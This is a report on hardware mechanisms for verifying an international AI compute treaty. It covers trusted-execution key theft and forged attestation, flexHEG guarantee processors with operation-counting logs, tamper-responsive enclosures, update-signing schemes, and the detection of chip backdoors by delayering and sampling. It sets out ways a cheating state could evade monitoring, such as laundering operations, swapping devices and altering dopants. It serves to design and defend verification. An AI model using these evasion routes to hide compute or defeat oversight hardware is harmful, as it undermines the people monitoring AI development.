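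With a registry, each stolen key lets the Prover lie about only one machine. If a data centre has N equal machines and the Prover steals the keys of k of them, it can hide at most k/N of the total capacity. In Gloria Z's data centre of 10,000 GPUs, 1% of capacity was enough for a banned run. That is 100 GPUs, or 13 servers with eight GPUs each. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes. At that rate, 13 servers would take a little over three hours, not counting preparation. A registry therefore limits the damage, but the limit offers little protection if the Prover can steal keys this quickly.

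Inspections help if the theft leaves visible traces. Inspectors who opened 300 of the 1,250 servers at random would have about a 97% chance of picking at least one of the 13. But technicians routinely remove and replace memory modules, so an ordinary server might look untouched once the interposer was gone. The Verifier would need seals on the servers from the start, or surprise visits to check what a machine is really running.

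The key a vendor uses to certify its chips is far more dangerous, because whoever controls it can certify that a newly made key belongs to any chip, real or imaginary. A registry of serial numbers would be useless against this. A registry of public keys that inspectors had collected from the chips themselves would still show that the new key was unregistered, at least until the chips received new keys for some legitimate reason.

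Even that registry fails if the vendor kept copies of the private keys it put into the chips. ANSSI includes this possibility in its definition of the manufacturer as attacker. A Prover with those copies could sign for every chip on the list without opening any servers, so inspectors would find every seal intact. It could then hide the capacity of the whole data centre, instead of only a k/N share.

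Anyone who could use NVIDIA's signing key could also install firmware that misreports the GPU's state. An attacker may not need the key. According to Unmitigated Risk, in February 2025 Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode, the lowest layer of their software, that could let an attacker load a malicious version.

Forged attestation reports can also be used to steal secrets. In the safety test described earlier, a Prover that could forge the report would receive the Verifier's questions outside any enclave. If the test ran on the Verifier's premises, a Verifier that could forge the report would receive the model's weights.

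The United States would also have a better chance than China of obtaining vendor keys, because it could try to compel its own companies by law, whereas China would need a spy or a successful break-in. Gloria Z thinks collusion by a vendor "may not be so far-fetched" when national security or trillions of dollars are at stake. None of the attacks above obtained a server vendor's certifying key, so this concern rests on what governments could do, not on what researchers have shown. But a Chinese Verifier couldn't easily rule out collusion by studying the product. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how the system works from scattered and incomplete disclosures. It found only one open-source component, the GPU's kernel module, and could offer only reasoned speculation about some of the others.

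### Which weaknesses could effort fix?

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to confidence in the security features of AI chips. They attribute two to past or present practice and consider the other four inherent in high-performance chips.

Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA, among others, have had failures in secure boot, and some of the people who got past such protections were individuals with small budgets. But security can improve. Breaking the software lock on an iPhone was common in the early 2010s, and publicly known methods now work only on phones that have not been updated for years.

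Poor security practice is the other problem companies could fix. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. When the paper appeared in 2025, NVIDIA had no programme to reward people for reporting flaws, and companies that did rarely offered more than $100,000, even for the most serious hardware flaws. Leading AI chips also lack a separate region reserved for security, which many of the experts interviewed wanted because it would be simpler to protect. NVIDIA's GPUs instead use a processor that also has other duties. A chipmaker could change all this in a future generation if it decided security was worth the money.

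Cloud services have a similar gap. ANSSI finds that customers of confidential virtual machines cannot currently check every step of the start-up chain, because the cloud company supplies the first piece of software and often keeps its source code closed. Technical solutions exist for customers who control the whole server, so a Prover that owns its servers could adopt them and show the Verifier the complete chain.

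The first inherent problem is the trade-off between security and speed, which the history of SGX illustrates. ANSSI reports that the original version didn't let a program change its memory layout after start-up. The second version did, and gave up memory integrity protection for performance and flexibility. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, early enclaves encrypted at most 256 megabytes, which was small enough to allow much stronger encryption. Server enclaves have to cover far more memory, and their faster encryption produces the predictable patterns that WireTap and TEE.fail exploited. The designers accepted that weakness to make the product fast, so better testing alone would not have removed it.

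High-performance chips also come from long supply chains, and at least one side may distrust the designer or the factory. The open designs and chip scans that Baker and colleagues propose might solve this. The Prover also controls the chips' surroundings, and Baker and colleagues expect cameras and more secure designs to help with that.

Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. They can update most firmware, but not the part stored in read-only memory. If the treaty depends on a feature with a permanent flaw, the states may have to replace millions of AI chips or accept the flaw.

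Other devices share these problems, but Baker and colleagues argue that they are worst when a single chip both does the AI work and verifies it. A security improvement may then make the whole product slower, delay it, or force the company to change its supply chain. The company has to weigh every such change against its commercial reasons for making the chip.

### Patches, guards and "secure enough"

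Supporters of commercial enclaves can point out that vendors fix many flaws, sometimes even when their own rules don't require it. In December 2025, AMD released updates for a flaw that might let an attacker with physical access run code on the chip's security processor. AMD says in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the flaw lay outside its threat model but that it decided to help anyway. AMD (2026) published another list of server-processor flaws in February, several of them in its enclave technology. Gloria Z doesn't regard a large number of flaws as proof that the approach is broken, because complex systems always have bugs. She also expects AI systems that are good at finding flaws to speed up repairs, though she notes that they also increase the level of security needed.

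Patching gives the Verifier limited protection. Microcode updates cannot repair the memory encryption that TEE.fail defeats. A patch also helps only if the Verifier rejects reports from unpatched machines. Unmitigated Risk cites a 2022 study, SGX.Fail, which found that vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws. And vendors can fix only the flaws they know about, while a state planning to cheat, unlike university researchers, would keep its discoveries secret.

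Guards are a better defense against physical attacks. TEE.fail demonstrated its attack on a laboratory copy of BuilderNet, a service for assembling blocks of cryptocurrency transactions. Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, replied that the real service was not at risk, because it restricts who may run the machines to avoid such attacks. A treaty could restrict access in a similar way, but the Prover owns the site, so the Verifier or both sides would have to control the guards and cameras.

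Under that arrangement, the Verifier would rely mainly on the watch over the building, and the enclave would protect against remote attacks and administrators. A cheat would have to get past both. But guards who arrive when the treaty takes effect cannot undo what the Prover did earlier to chips it has had for years. If the Prover copied the signing keys before monitoring began, it could use them later without going near the machines. The states could give the chips new keys under joint supervision, but only if the hardware allows it and the Prover has not also copied the deeper secrets from which the chips derive those keys.

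Baker and colleagues concede that existing on-chip features may prove secure enough. Nobody has shown that a government could run a large cheating operation on thousands of servers for months without a leak, a mistake or a suspicious power reading. Ansari suggests adapting the counters in today's chips for domestic regulation, where the companies cooperate, and using a separate processor in a protected enclosure where the parties need more assurance.

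Baker and colleagues also consider avoiding the conflict between speed and security by using separate devices for AI computation and checking. The AI chip could then remain as fast as its maker wants, and the checking device wouldn't have to be fast enough to train a model.

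## What would a purpose-built module consist of?

In a flexHEG, the AI chip does the AI work, and a smaller, simpler processor beside it, called the guarantee processor, does the checking. A secure enclosure surrounds both. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete flexHEG, so the evidence consists of designs, partial prototypes and the record of older security devices. Dalrymple, who proposed the idea, explains in *flexHEG* (2025) that the device has to protect its owner's secrets, keep working, and give nobody a hidden way to watch the owner.

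The fullest description is in three reports from April 2025 commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives an overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) works through the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how states might use the hardware.

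### The guarantee processor

In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the AI chip. The interlock can read or block anything that passes through it. This lets the Verifier find out which chips are working together without relying on the AI chips to report it. A monitor beside the path would be easier to build, but the Prover could also feed it false readings more easily.

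Before a job starts, the guarantee processors set up an encrypted network:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others and gives the ID of each.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it will send to. It can use a table stored on the device or ask an outside authority, which can refuse permission or limit the time and bandwidth.
3. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, to every approved receiver.
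4. The receivers decrypt the session key and use it to read and authenticate whatever arrives from that sender.

A chip outside the declared group would receive only encrypted data, so in the running example, the Prover couldn't secretly add 5,000 chips to a job it had declared as using 500.

Each sender uses one session key for all its receivers, because AI jobs often send the same data to many chips at once. An attacker who broke into one module could therefore read or fake the traffic of every device that had sent it a key. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders also periodically sign a summary of their traffic with their private keys. This would expose fake messages but would not stop the attacker from reading real ones.

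One reason to put the interlock at the network rather than next to the AI chip's memory is that encryption would take less computing power. An H100 can exchange about 128 gigabytes a second with the wider network, 900 with neighbouring GPUs over NVLink and 3,000 with its own memory. At roughly 75 operations per byte, encrypting those flows would take computing power equal to about 0.5%, 3% and 11% of the chip's own.

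The guarantee processor also needs a description of the job to tell training from inference. Relying on typical patterns in power use and traffic would produce false alarms, and a developer might not want to disprove them by revealing its real work. Petrie and Aarne recommend research on a more exact method, in which the developer's software would declare each operation as it happens, for instance "multiply these two blocks of memory and send the result to chip 7". Together, the declarations form a compute graph, a record of every step behind a result. The guarantee processors could use this graph to check whether a cluster declared for inference is performing gradient descent, the standard procedure for training.

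The Prover could declare false operations, so the guarantee processor would recompute a random part of the results. A Blackwell chip has 192 computing units, and a guarantee processor as powerful as one of them could repeat about 0.5% of the work. If the Prover falsified 1,000 results, the guarantee processor would have about a 99.5% chance of checking at least one of them. That assumes the Prover can't predict which results will be checked or falsify what the guarantee processor reads from memory.

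The record also grows quickly. If each AI chip produces 10 kilobytes of declarations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips produces a gigabyte a second. No single module could store the whole graph for long, so the analysis would have to be split across several modules. Nobody has yet worked out how to do this for most rules.

### Counting operations without counting twice

Counting operations is simpler, and Petrie and Aarne describe in detail how to do it. Suppose the treaty limits the number of operations that go into any one model. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true total is 3,000. Chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so the error would soon make the count useless.

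Their solution is for each interlock to keep a log with a separate line for every chip that could have influenced its data:

1. The operator switches the AI chips off and on again to clear their memory. Each interlock creates a new session ID and sets its own count to zero.
2. The interlock adds the operations that its own AI chip performs to its own line.
3. It attaches its entire log to the front of any data it sends.
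4. A receiving interlock copies any lines it does not have. Where it already has a line for a chip, it keeps the higher number and never adds the two.

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

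Both logs now add up to 3,000. If A and B both send results to a third chip, that chip receives the line for A twice but stores it once. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that chips in a large job send each other. At the end, the modules can sign a certificate stating that the model took fewer operations than the limit, without revealing the exact number.

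Long messages need an extra rule, because the AI chip might keep calculating after the log has gone out and put the new results in the rest of the message. The interlock would add an allowance to its count in advance and halt the message if the chip exceeded it. The allowances don't build up, because the receivers keep the highest number instead of adding the numbers together.

A Prover could also launder operations. It could train a model up to the limit, export the weights and bring them back as "data" for a new run with a count of zero. The interlock would record a hash of all outside data, and an auditor would later confirm that the data was, say, human writing. The alternative is to make outside data wait. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, a Prover that wanted 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count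 ten waits and get 30.)

This arithmetic requires each interlock to have a count of the operations its AI chip has performed. The count could come from the chip's performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip or a rough estimate based on power use. If it comes from the counters, the AI chip is again part of the trusted computing base. The log also leaves out work that never contributes to a message, such as failed attempts at generating training examples.

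### The enclosure

Petrie and Aarne say a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for an agreement that only requires verification. A treaty that requires chips to refuse forbidden work needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, because a Prover that no longer minds getting caught could otherwise break the module and do the work anyway.

A tamper-responsive enclosure has a fine mesh of conducting wire in its walls. Drilling or cutting changes the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, and a circuit inside detects the change. Other sensors would detect laser light, radiation, and abnormal temperatures or voltages. Several independent sensors should be able to trigger the response, so that an attacker can't disable them all at a single point. A battery keeps the sensors running when someone unplugs the machine.

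The module could also derive its secret key from tiny irregularities in its enclosure, a technique called a physically unclonable function. Damaging the enclosure destroys the key, even if the module has no battery. But the module may take seconds to measure the enclosure and recreate the key, while active sensors respond in about a thousandth of a second.

Besides erasing its keys and any confidential data, a module that detected an intrusion would stop sending the regular "all OK" signal, which would tell the Verifier to investigate. If the treaty requires it, the module can also destroy the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three methods:

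- Capacitors, charged during normal operation, send a damaging surge through the chip. Engineers could add these to existing boards.
- Antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage permanently connects, change the chip's wiring so that it no longer works. The chipmaker has to build them in by the thousand.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, melts critical parts. This is the most experimental method.

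A Prover would worry that a rival could trigger the tamper response from abroad. The overview report's design therefore keeps it separate from the guarantee processor, so that no message or software update can set it off.

Cooling makes the enclosure harder to build. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry the heat through a wall that is supposed to keep probes out. Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path through it, with a radio sensor to detect changes in its shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

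An enclosure around a whole server or rack is quicker to design than one around each chip, but someone has to open it when a part fails. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,000 GPUs, stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware, which is at most about 360 hardware faults. At that rate, an enclosure with eight GPUs would have about one fault a year, and a rack with 72 would have about eleven. Not every fault requires opening the enclosure, and the builder could include spare chips, but each repair that does require opening it gives the Prover an excuse to break a seal.

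### From a box in the server to a block on the chip

Engineers could put the guarantee processor in several places. The closer it is to the AI chip's circuits, the more it can observe and the harder it is to deceive.

| Location | What it can observe | How a Prover might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in card or management module in the server | Power use, and perhaps the contents of GPU memory | Feed it false readings, since it is off the main data path |
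| Replacement network card | All traffic through the card, and perhaps GPU memory | Use connections that bypass the card, or falsify memory readings |
| Separate small chip beside the AI chip, or logic in its memory | The model's weights and working data, depending on the connection | Alter delicate connections inside the package |
| Block on the AI chip itself | Instructions, memory and internal state | Use advanced laboratory tools, or hide a flaw in the chip's design |

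The plug-in card is the easiest retrofit. Many servers already have a removable module that controls power and start-up, and a flexHEG version could replace it. NVIDIA also lets other companies' devices read GPU memory directly, although its confidential mode blocked this when Petrie and Aarne wrote. The data passes through several components on its way to the card, and a capable attacker might alter any of those components.

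Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the best place for outside engineers to start. Amazon already fits its own network cards to NVIDIA's racks and uses cards of this kind in its cloud to isolate customers' virtual machines. The card sits on the main path between servers, so it can act as an interlock. The largest cloud companies would have to adapt or replace their network security, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be costly.

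The network card can't monitor NVLink traffic between GPUs, because that traffic doesn't pass through it. This gap grows with each generation of hardware, and a single rack can now join 72 GPUs over NVLink. A network tap outside the rack would miss that traffic too. The designers could treat the rack as one very large accelerator and enclose all of it, but they would then have to deal with the faults and heat of 72 chips.

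A block on the AI chip itself would avoid these problems. To tamper with it, an attacker would need something like a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and rewires microscopic circuits. The factory would also make the guarantee processor and the AI chip together, so a Prover couldn't divert chips before someone added the monitor. But only the chipmaker can build this block, and nobody can add it to existing chips. Outsiders would also find it harder to audit a monitor whose circuits run throughout a secret design, so Petrie and Aarne propose confining it to a separate block whose design the company can publish.

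A firmware update could turn a processor already on the AI chip into a makeshift guarantee processor. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small management processors on each GPU, and the one that communicates with the CPU can access everything on the chip. But NVIDIA would have to write or approve the firmware, and the Verifier would again depend on a closed commercial chip.

### Who can change the rules?

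The modules would need updates to fix bugs and keep up with changes in AI. On a phone, the manufacturer signs each update. A flexHEG could instead store the public keys of n parties and install an update only when k of them have signed it. The guarantee processor would hash the new firmware, check each signature against the stored keys, and count at most one valid signature per party.

Suppose five states have one vote each and an update needs four votes. Any two states can block it, since blocking takes n − k + 1 votes when an update needs k out of n. One state alone can't, so the other four could pass a rule that slows down the type of chip that state relies on. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to demand a veto, which means a small group of approvers who must all agree (k = n). The drawback is that no rule could be stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver wanted.

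A Prover might not install a stricter update. To prevent this, each version could expire after a fixed period, perhaps three months, and the module would then lock the AI chip until it received a newer one. But an approver that had secretly unlocked its own chips could refuse to sign anything, which would lock everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version.

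This creates another loophole if too few signatures are needed, because a state could publicly sign the strict new version while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. The states could keep their signing keys inside guarantee processors that number everything they sign. This might make conflicting signatures impossible, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

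An agreement based only on verification avoids most of these problems. The Prover installs updates when it chooses, and each signed report specifies the rules the module checked. The Verifier can then object to an outdated version through diplomacy, and no foreign government can stop the Prover's chips by withholding a signature.

### Why specialisation should help

A guarantee processor does far fewer jobs than a GPU, so it can have a smaller trusted computing base. Customers don't compare its speed with a competitor's, and its design contains few trade secrets, so its makers could publish the whole design. Aarne and Petrie think a slower, open process with expert review could produce significantly more secure chips than commercial makers, whose customers can seldom judge a chip's security.

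Designers could build on OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are open root-of-trust projects, and on seL4, an open operating-system core. These projects have limited resources, though Aarne and Petrie note that governments or philanthropists could provide more. Dalrymple points to HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs.

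The open designs still lack much of what a flexHEG needs. Petrie and Aarne want enough computing power to check AI work, storage for months of logs, and protection against voltage glitches. In a glitch attack, someone disturbs the power supply just as a chip checks a signature, so that the chip accepts unauthorised firmware. A network-card interlock would also have to encrypt 800 gigabits a second or more, and its makers would have to upgrade it as networks got faster, although the performance demands would be lower than for a GPU.

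Mathematical proofs can help with the software and the processor's logic but are much less useful for the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie describe physical protection as a less established science and expect existing products to fall short of what states would need.

### The record of dedicated devices

The closest existing products are hardware security modules, which banks and other organisations use to guard cryptographic keys. The US government standard FIPS 140-3 rates them on four levels. At Level 4, the highest, a module must have a protective envelope that is very likely to detect penetration from any direction, and must immediately erase its unprotected secrets when penetration is detected. It must also protect itself against abnormal voltages, abnormal temperatures and attempts to induce errors.

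In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at the top level of the FIPS 140 series, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. That is encouraging, but the makers publish little about their defences, and a government that had broken one would have no reason to announce it.

An earlier IBM device, the 4758, also had a top rating for its hardware. In 2001, Bond and Clayton at Cambridge extracted keys from it without getting through the enclosure, by exploiting a flaw in the commands of its banking software.

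Something similar happened to a trusted platform module, a small chip that stores a computer's keys and signs attestation reports. The chip, made by STMicroelectronics, was certified to level EAL4+ under Common Criteria, a different scheme from FIPS. In *TPM-Fail* (2020), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues measured how long it took to produce signatures. The time varied slightly with secret numbers in the calculation, and after fewer than 40,000 measurements they could work out the private key.

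These failures weaken the case for specialisation without refuting it. Both devices were much simpler than a GPU and had passed an official evaluation, yet attackers got the keys without opening them. A guarantee processor would have more complicated software than either. An open design would at least let both states look for such flaws themselves and measure how long a sample device takes to sign before they installed thousands.

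A certificate for a small security card does not show that the same protection would work around a hot AI server. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but say the cost per device is hard to estimate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

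The cost of tampering with each module matters most to a Prover that wants to hide a training run, because it has to tamper with many, whereas a thief may need only one.

### What the designers concede

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that preceded the reports, stated that governments would need assurance that no credible effort to break the rules could succeed. Petrie and Aarne now ask only that circumvention not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances.

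Dalrymple's original device would have enforced an agreed set of rules by itself. It would have sent no information to any authority, and nobody would have needed to know who owned it or where it was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which he co-wrote, judges this infeasible for early versions. A chip can't detect malicious intent, and many safety rules are still too vague to turn into a program. Nobody could justify fully trusting a physical defence until it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to visit, and they would need a register of the devices and their locations. The reports therefore use a broader definition than *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), one that includes devices that only verify.

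In the overview, a modest first version might combine the confidential-computing features of existing chips, a custom network card for one server or a small group of servers, and locks, seals, sensors and cameras. If someone broke in, the system could erase its memory and the code it needs to start. This version would add an independent check on network traffic, but it would still depend on the commercial vendors' keys and on guards.

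### What people have built

One existing flexHEG prototype takes detailed measurements of power use, according to Petrie and Aarne. It tests only one source of evidence, not the whole design. A project listed in PL Network's directory is designing open, tamper-proof GPUs that could enforce rules locally. Its team reports showing prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, and raising seed money from philanthropists. Such demonstrations show that a mechanism can work, but not that it would survive a determined attack.

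TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement for the company, jonathan h claims that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip. The advertisement also seeks an engineer to design and prototype the hardware, so the claim describes the company's goal rather than a test result.

Researchers at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented a tamper response they had developed and tested, which destroys a GPU using products that anyone can buy. They suggest that manufacturers could package valuable chips with a tamper sensor and this mechanism already attached. Detecting tampering is harder than destroying the GPU, because the sensor has to catch every real attack and ignore ordinary bumps and repairs.

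*New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* also invites proposals for a simpler mechanism, a prototype that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers messages from servers in known places. This could help show that declared chips have not moved, but it wouldn't reveal what they were doing.

The military project GUARD has the most powerful backers. It pairs a separate security component with NVIDIA GPUs, according to the US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025). The component is meant to confirm that the surroundings are safe before the GPU may process critical information. The defence company Northrop Grumman leads the work. Its tasks include proof-of-concept demonstrations and security testing, according to MMEC's *GUARD* (2026), a factsheet from the US consortium that runs the project. The University of Maryland is looking for side-channel leaks, and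 NVIDIA advises on the GPU's architecture.

Like a flexHEG, GUARD uses a separate device to control whether a commercial GPU can run. But it is for equipment that American forces use in the field, whose owner wants the protection to work. No foreign inspector needs to trust it, and the US military would have good reason to keep the details of its defences secret.

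## Can rival states both trust a device they design together?

Two rival states could probably come to trust a simple recording device they designed together. They could hardly trust a chip as complicated as an AI accelerator, because nobody knows how to check a finished one without destroying it. Joint design is attractive because neither state has to rely on a device its rival made or on a company subject to its rival's laws. Nuclear arms control has had the same problem since the 1990s, and American and Russian laboratories spent years developing a shared instrument and got as far as demonstrating it in 2009.

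MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, divide the problem into two jobs. The host, who corresponds to the Prover, must ensure that the instrument can't reveal the host's secrets, which they call certification. The inspecting side, or Verifier, must ensure that the readings are true, which they call authentication. Either job is fairly straightforward alone, but both sides want to be the last to examine the instrument in private. The Verifier's engineers could use that last turn to add a hidden transmitter, and the Prover's could use it to make the instrument give false readings.

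### Letting chance choose the device

MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at the American nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, would make several identical copies and let the inspectors pick. Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues suggest similar precautions for AI. Put together, the procedure would look roughly like this:

1. Engineers from both states write the design together and keep it as simple as they can. Neither side may include a "black box", a part that the other doesn't fully understand. The documentation should be good enough for an outsider to build a copy.
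2. Both sides try to break the design before anyone makes the device. Harack and colleagues would also offer cash prizes to anyone in the world who finds a serious flaw, since even the United States and China might miss something.
3. A factory makes a batch of identical devices while observers from both sides watch the manufacture and assembly.
4. The Prover examines the batch until it is satisfied that nothing in it could leak secrets or cause damage.
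5. The Verifier picks devices at random. Some go to the data centre and some to the Verifier's own laboratory, which can take them apart. The rest stay under joint seal as spares.
6. Both sides test the chosen devices on site, install them in tamper-evident cases and restrict what they can transmit.

The Prover has the last private access to the devices, but it doesn't know which copies the Verifier will install. Suppose there are ten copies, and the Verifier randomly picks one to install in the data centre and another to dismantle. The Prover's best plan is to alter five. The chance that the Verifier installs an altered copy and dismantles a clean one is then 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the Verifier dismantles four copies, the Prover's best chance of going undetected falls to about 11%. These odds assume that dismantling always reveals the change and that nobody swaps a device after the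 selection.

Preventing a swap is hard because the Prover has to guard the devices once it has approved them, and the Verifier has to guard them once it has made its choice, inside a building the Prover owns. MacArthur and colleagues admit that this can become cumbersome and expensive, and that how to carry out random selection in practice is not well understood. They were considering one instrument for one inspection visit, whereas a data centre with 1,250 eight-GPU servers might need a device for every server, plus replacements for years.

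They also assume that both governments want the agreement to work, and don't cover the case where one is uncommitted. The design work depends on good faith, even though the random draw doesn't. A state that planned to cheat could send engineers to object to every feature likely to catch it, or to delay the work. If the other side walked away, it would have no device.

### Does the chip match the drawing?

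Even with an open design, the states need to check that the factory built the chip as designed. Baker and colleagues propose doing this in two steps. First, technicians strip a chip one layer at a time (delayering), photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the designers' published layout. Software then reconstructs the circuit from the layout to confirm that it is the agreed circuit with nothing added. The chip industry already uses these methods to investigate chip failures and to gather evidence for lawsuits over copied designs.

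Instead of the second step, engineers could rerun the design software that turned the written description of the chip into a layout, and check whether the result matches. But that software can give different results from the same input, so a mismatch might not mean tampering. Rerunning it also takes a lot of computing power. Baker and colleagues quote Amazon's estimate that a single modern design uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores at once.

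Delayering a modern chip is slow because it can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres wide. Baker and colleagues suggest working on many copies in parallel and stripping each one down to a different layer. That would save time, but the complete picture would come from about a hundred different chips. If the factory had altered only one of them, technicians would see only one of its layers, which might not be the altered one. Scanning only the part of the chip that handles security would take less work, but a backdoor could be somewhere else.

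The hardest backdoor to find might be a change to a chip's dopants, the impurities added to small regions of silicon to make transistors work. Someone at the factory could change the dopants in a few transistors so that they always output 0 or always output 1. If those transistors belonged to the circuit that generates random numbers for the device's keys, that person could guess the keys. Ordinary images of the wiring would still match the published layout, so inspectors would need a method that shows the dopants, and they would need to use it on the right transistors.

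Baker and colleagues are moderately hopeful about detecting stealthy changes in general. They cite 2016 research suggesting that limited delayering may reveal even analogue backdoors, which are small added circuits that respond to gradually changing voltages and can escape normal logic tests. But an added circuit changes the visible layout, so this is weak evidence that delayering would reveal changes to dopants.

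Even if a chip matches its design exactly, the design itself could contain a backdoor. A published root of trust could even be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to anything that matters. If one state or its companies had written the design, the other state would have to look for such tricks afterwards. If the two states design the chip together, both teams can ask what each part is for before it is added.

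The software has a similar problem. Tolk (2007), in *Cryptography for Information Barriers*, notes that asking an untrusted computer for a hash of its own software is useless, since a compromised computer will display the value the inspector expects. He suggests a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret number. Using a new number each time, like the nonce in attestation, stops the computer from reusing an old answer, and the inspector can compare the result with that of a trusted machine. However, a compromised computer could hash a saved copy of the original program, so the device should have no spare memory to hold one. Baker and colleagues would also delayer the memory that stores the first start-up code, because the checks on all later code depend on it.

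The states would also have to agree on how the devices get their private keys and who signs updates. Otherwise a government would hold the keys instead of a vendor, and the same danger would remain. Baker and colleagues want a way to cancel a stolen key, so that one theft does not compromise a device permanently.

Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic than Baker and colleagues about the most advanced chips. No known technique can image tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers and leave the chip usable, and they doubt that even destructive methods are practical at that scale. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so dozens of clean samples don't prove that the remaining chips are clean. They conclude that the states would have to build an advanced chip together from the start. This would expose trade secrets of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC,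 which makes most of the leading chips. Harack and colleagues expect the companies and their governments to resist. Baker and colleagues reply that spies have reportedly stolen much of the leading chip designs already, so disclosure might do less harm than it seems.

### What a random sample can catch

The earlier calculation for opened devices assumed that an examination always finds an alteration. With backdoors this small, it may not. If a share f of the devices is altered and each examination finds an alteration with probability d, one random examination comes up empty with probability 1 − fd. The chance that n independent examinations all miss is therefore about

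(1 − fd)ⁿ.

The table shows the effect of d when a Prover has altered 1% of a large stock of devices.

| Chance that one examination reveals an alteration (d) | Chance of detection after 300 examinations | Examinations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

If its methods are moderately good, a Verifier can make up for missed alterations by examining more devices, as long as it can spare the devices it destroys. This depends on the examinations being independent. The 50% figure might mean that technicians overlook half of the alterations because of dirt or tiredness, in which case a second sample gives them another chance. But it might mean that nobody knows whether their microscope can show this type of change at all, in which case all the examinations succeed or fail together. The chance of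 detection is then about 48% after 300 examinations, and it never rises above 50% however many devices they destroy.

The formula is most misleading when every device has the same flaw. If the method can't reveal the flaw in the first device, it can't reveal it in the 300th, which is identical. Yet with f = 1 and d = 1%, the formula gives a 95% chance of detection after 300 examinations. The timing flaw in STMicroelectronics' certified security chip was this kind of shared flaw. Destroying more chips doesn't help against a shared flaw, so the money would be better spent on a different kind of examination, or on outsiders who try to break the design.

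Sampling protects the Prover less well than the Verifier, because a Verifier that wants to steal a model may need only one altered device. If one device out of 10,000 is altered and the Prover takes 300 apart, the Prover has a 3% chance of finding the altered one. Harack and colleagues consider inspection of finished chips hopeless wherever a single altered device could compromise the whole system.

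The Prover therefore needs to control what the devices can send out. Suppose each device may transmit one 32-byte hash per hour, or about 280 kilobytes a year. Extracting a terabyte of model weights would take about 3.6 million years through one device and about 360 years through 10,000 devices. But an encryption key can be as short as 32 bytes, so a single message could give a thief who had already copied the encrypted weights the key to decrypt them.

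Limiting the amount of data is therefore not enough, so Baker and colleagues would have the Prover restrict the content as well. If a message is supposed to be the hash of data that the Prover also has, the Prover can calculate the hash itself and block any message that differs. This works for a device that only records, but it is harder with secret tests because the Prover can't predict the answer.

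### How nuclear inspectors tried it

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. According to IAEA (2001), they wanted to develop a new way for the agency to verify nuclear material that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes. Inspectors needed evidence that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon, but an ordinary radiation measurement would also have revealed secrets about the weapon's design.

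The experts' solution was an information barrier, meaning equipment and procedures that let an instrument process secret measurements but pass on only an agreed, harmless answer. In the general layout described in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation*, the radiation detectors and the component that compares their readings with agreed thresholds are inside the barrier. The display, controls and power supply are outside, where the operator can reach them. Everything that crosses the barrier passes through a filter that lets out only unclassified information.

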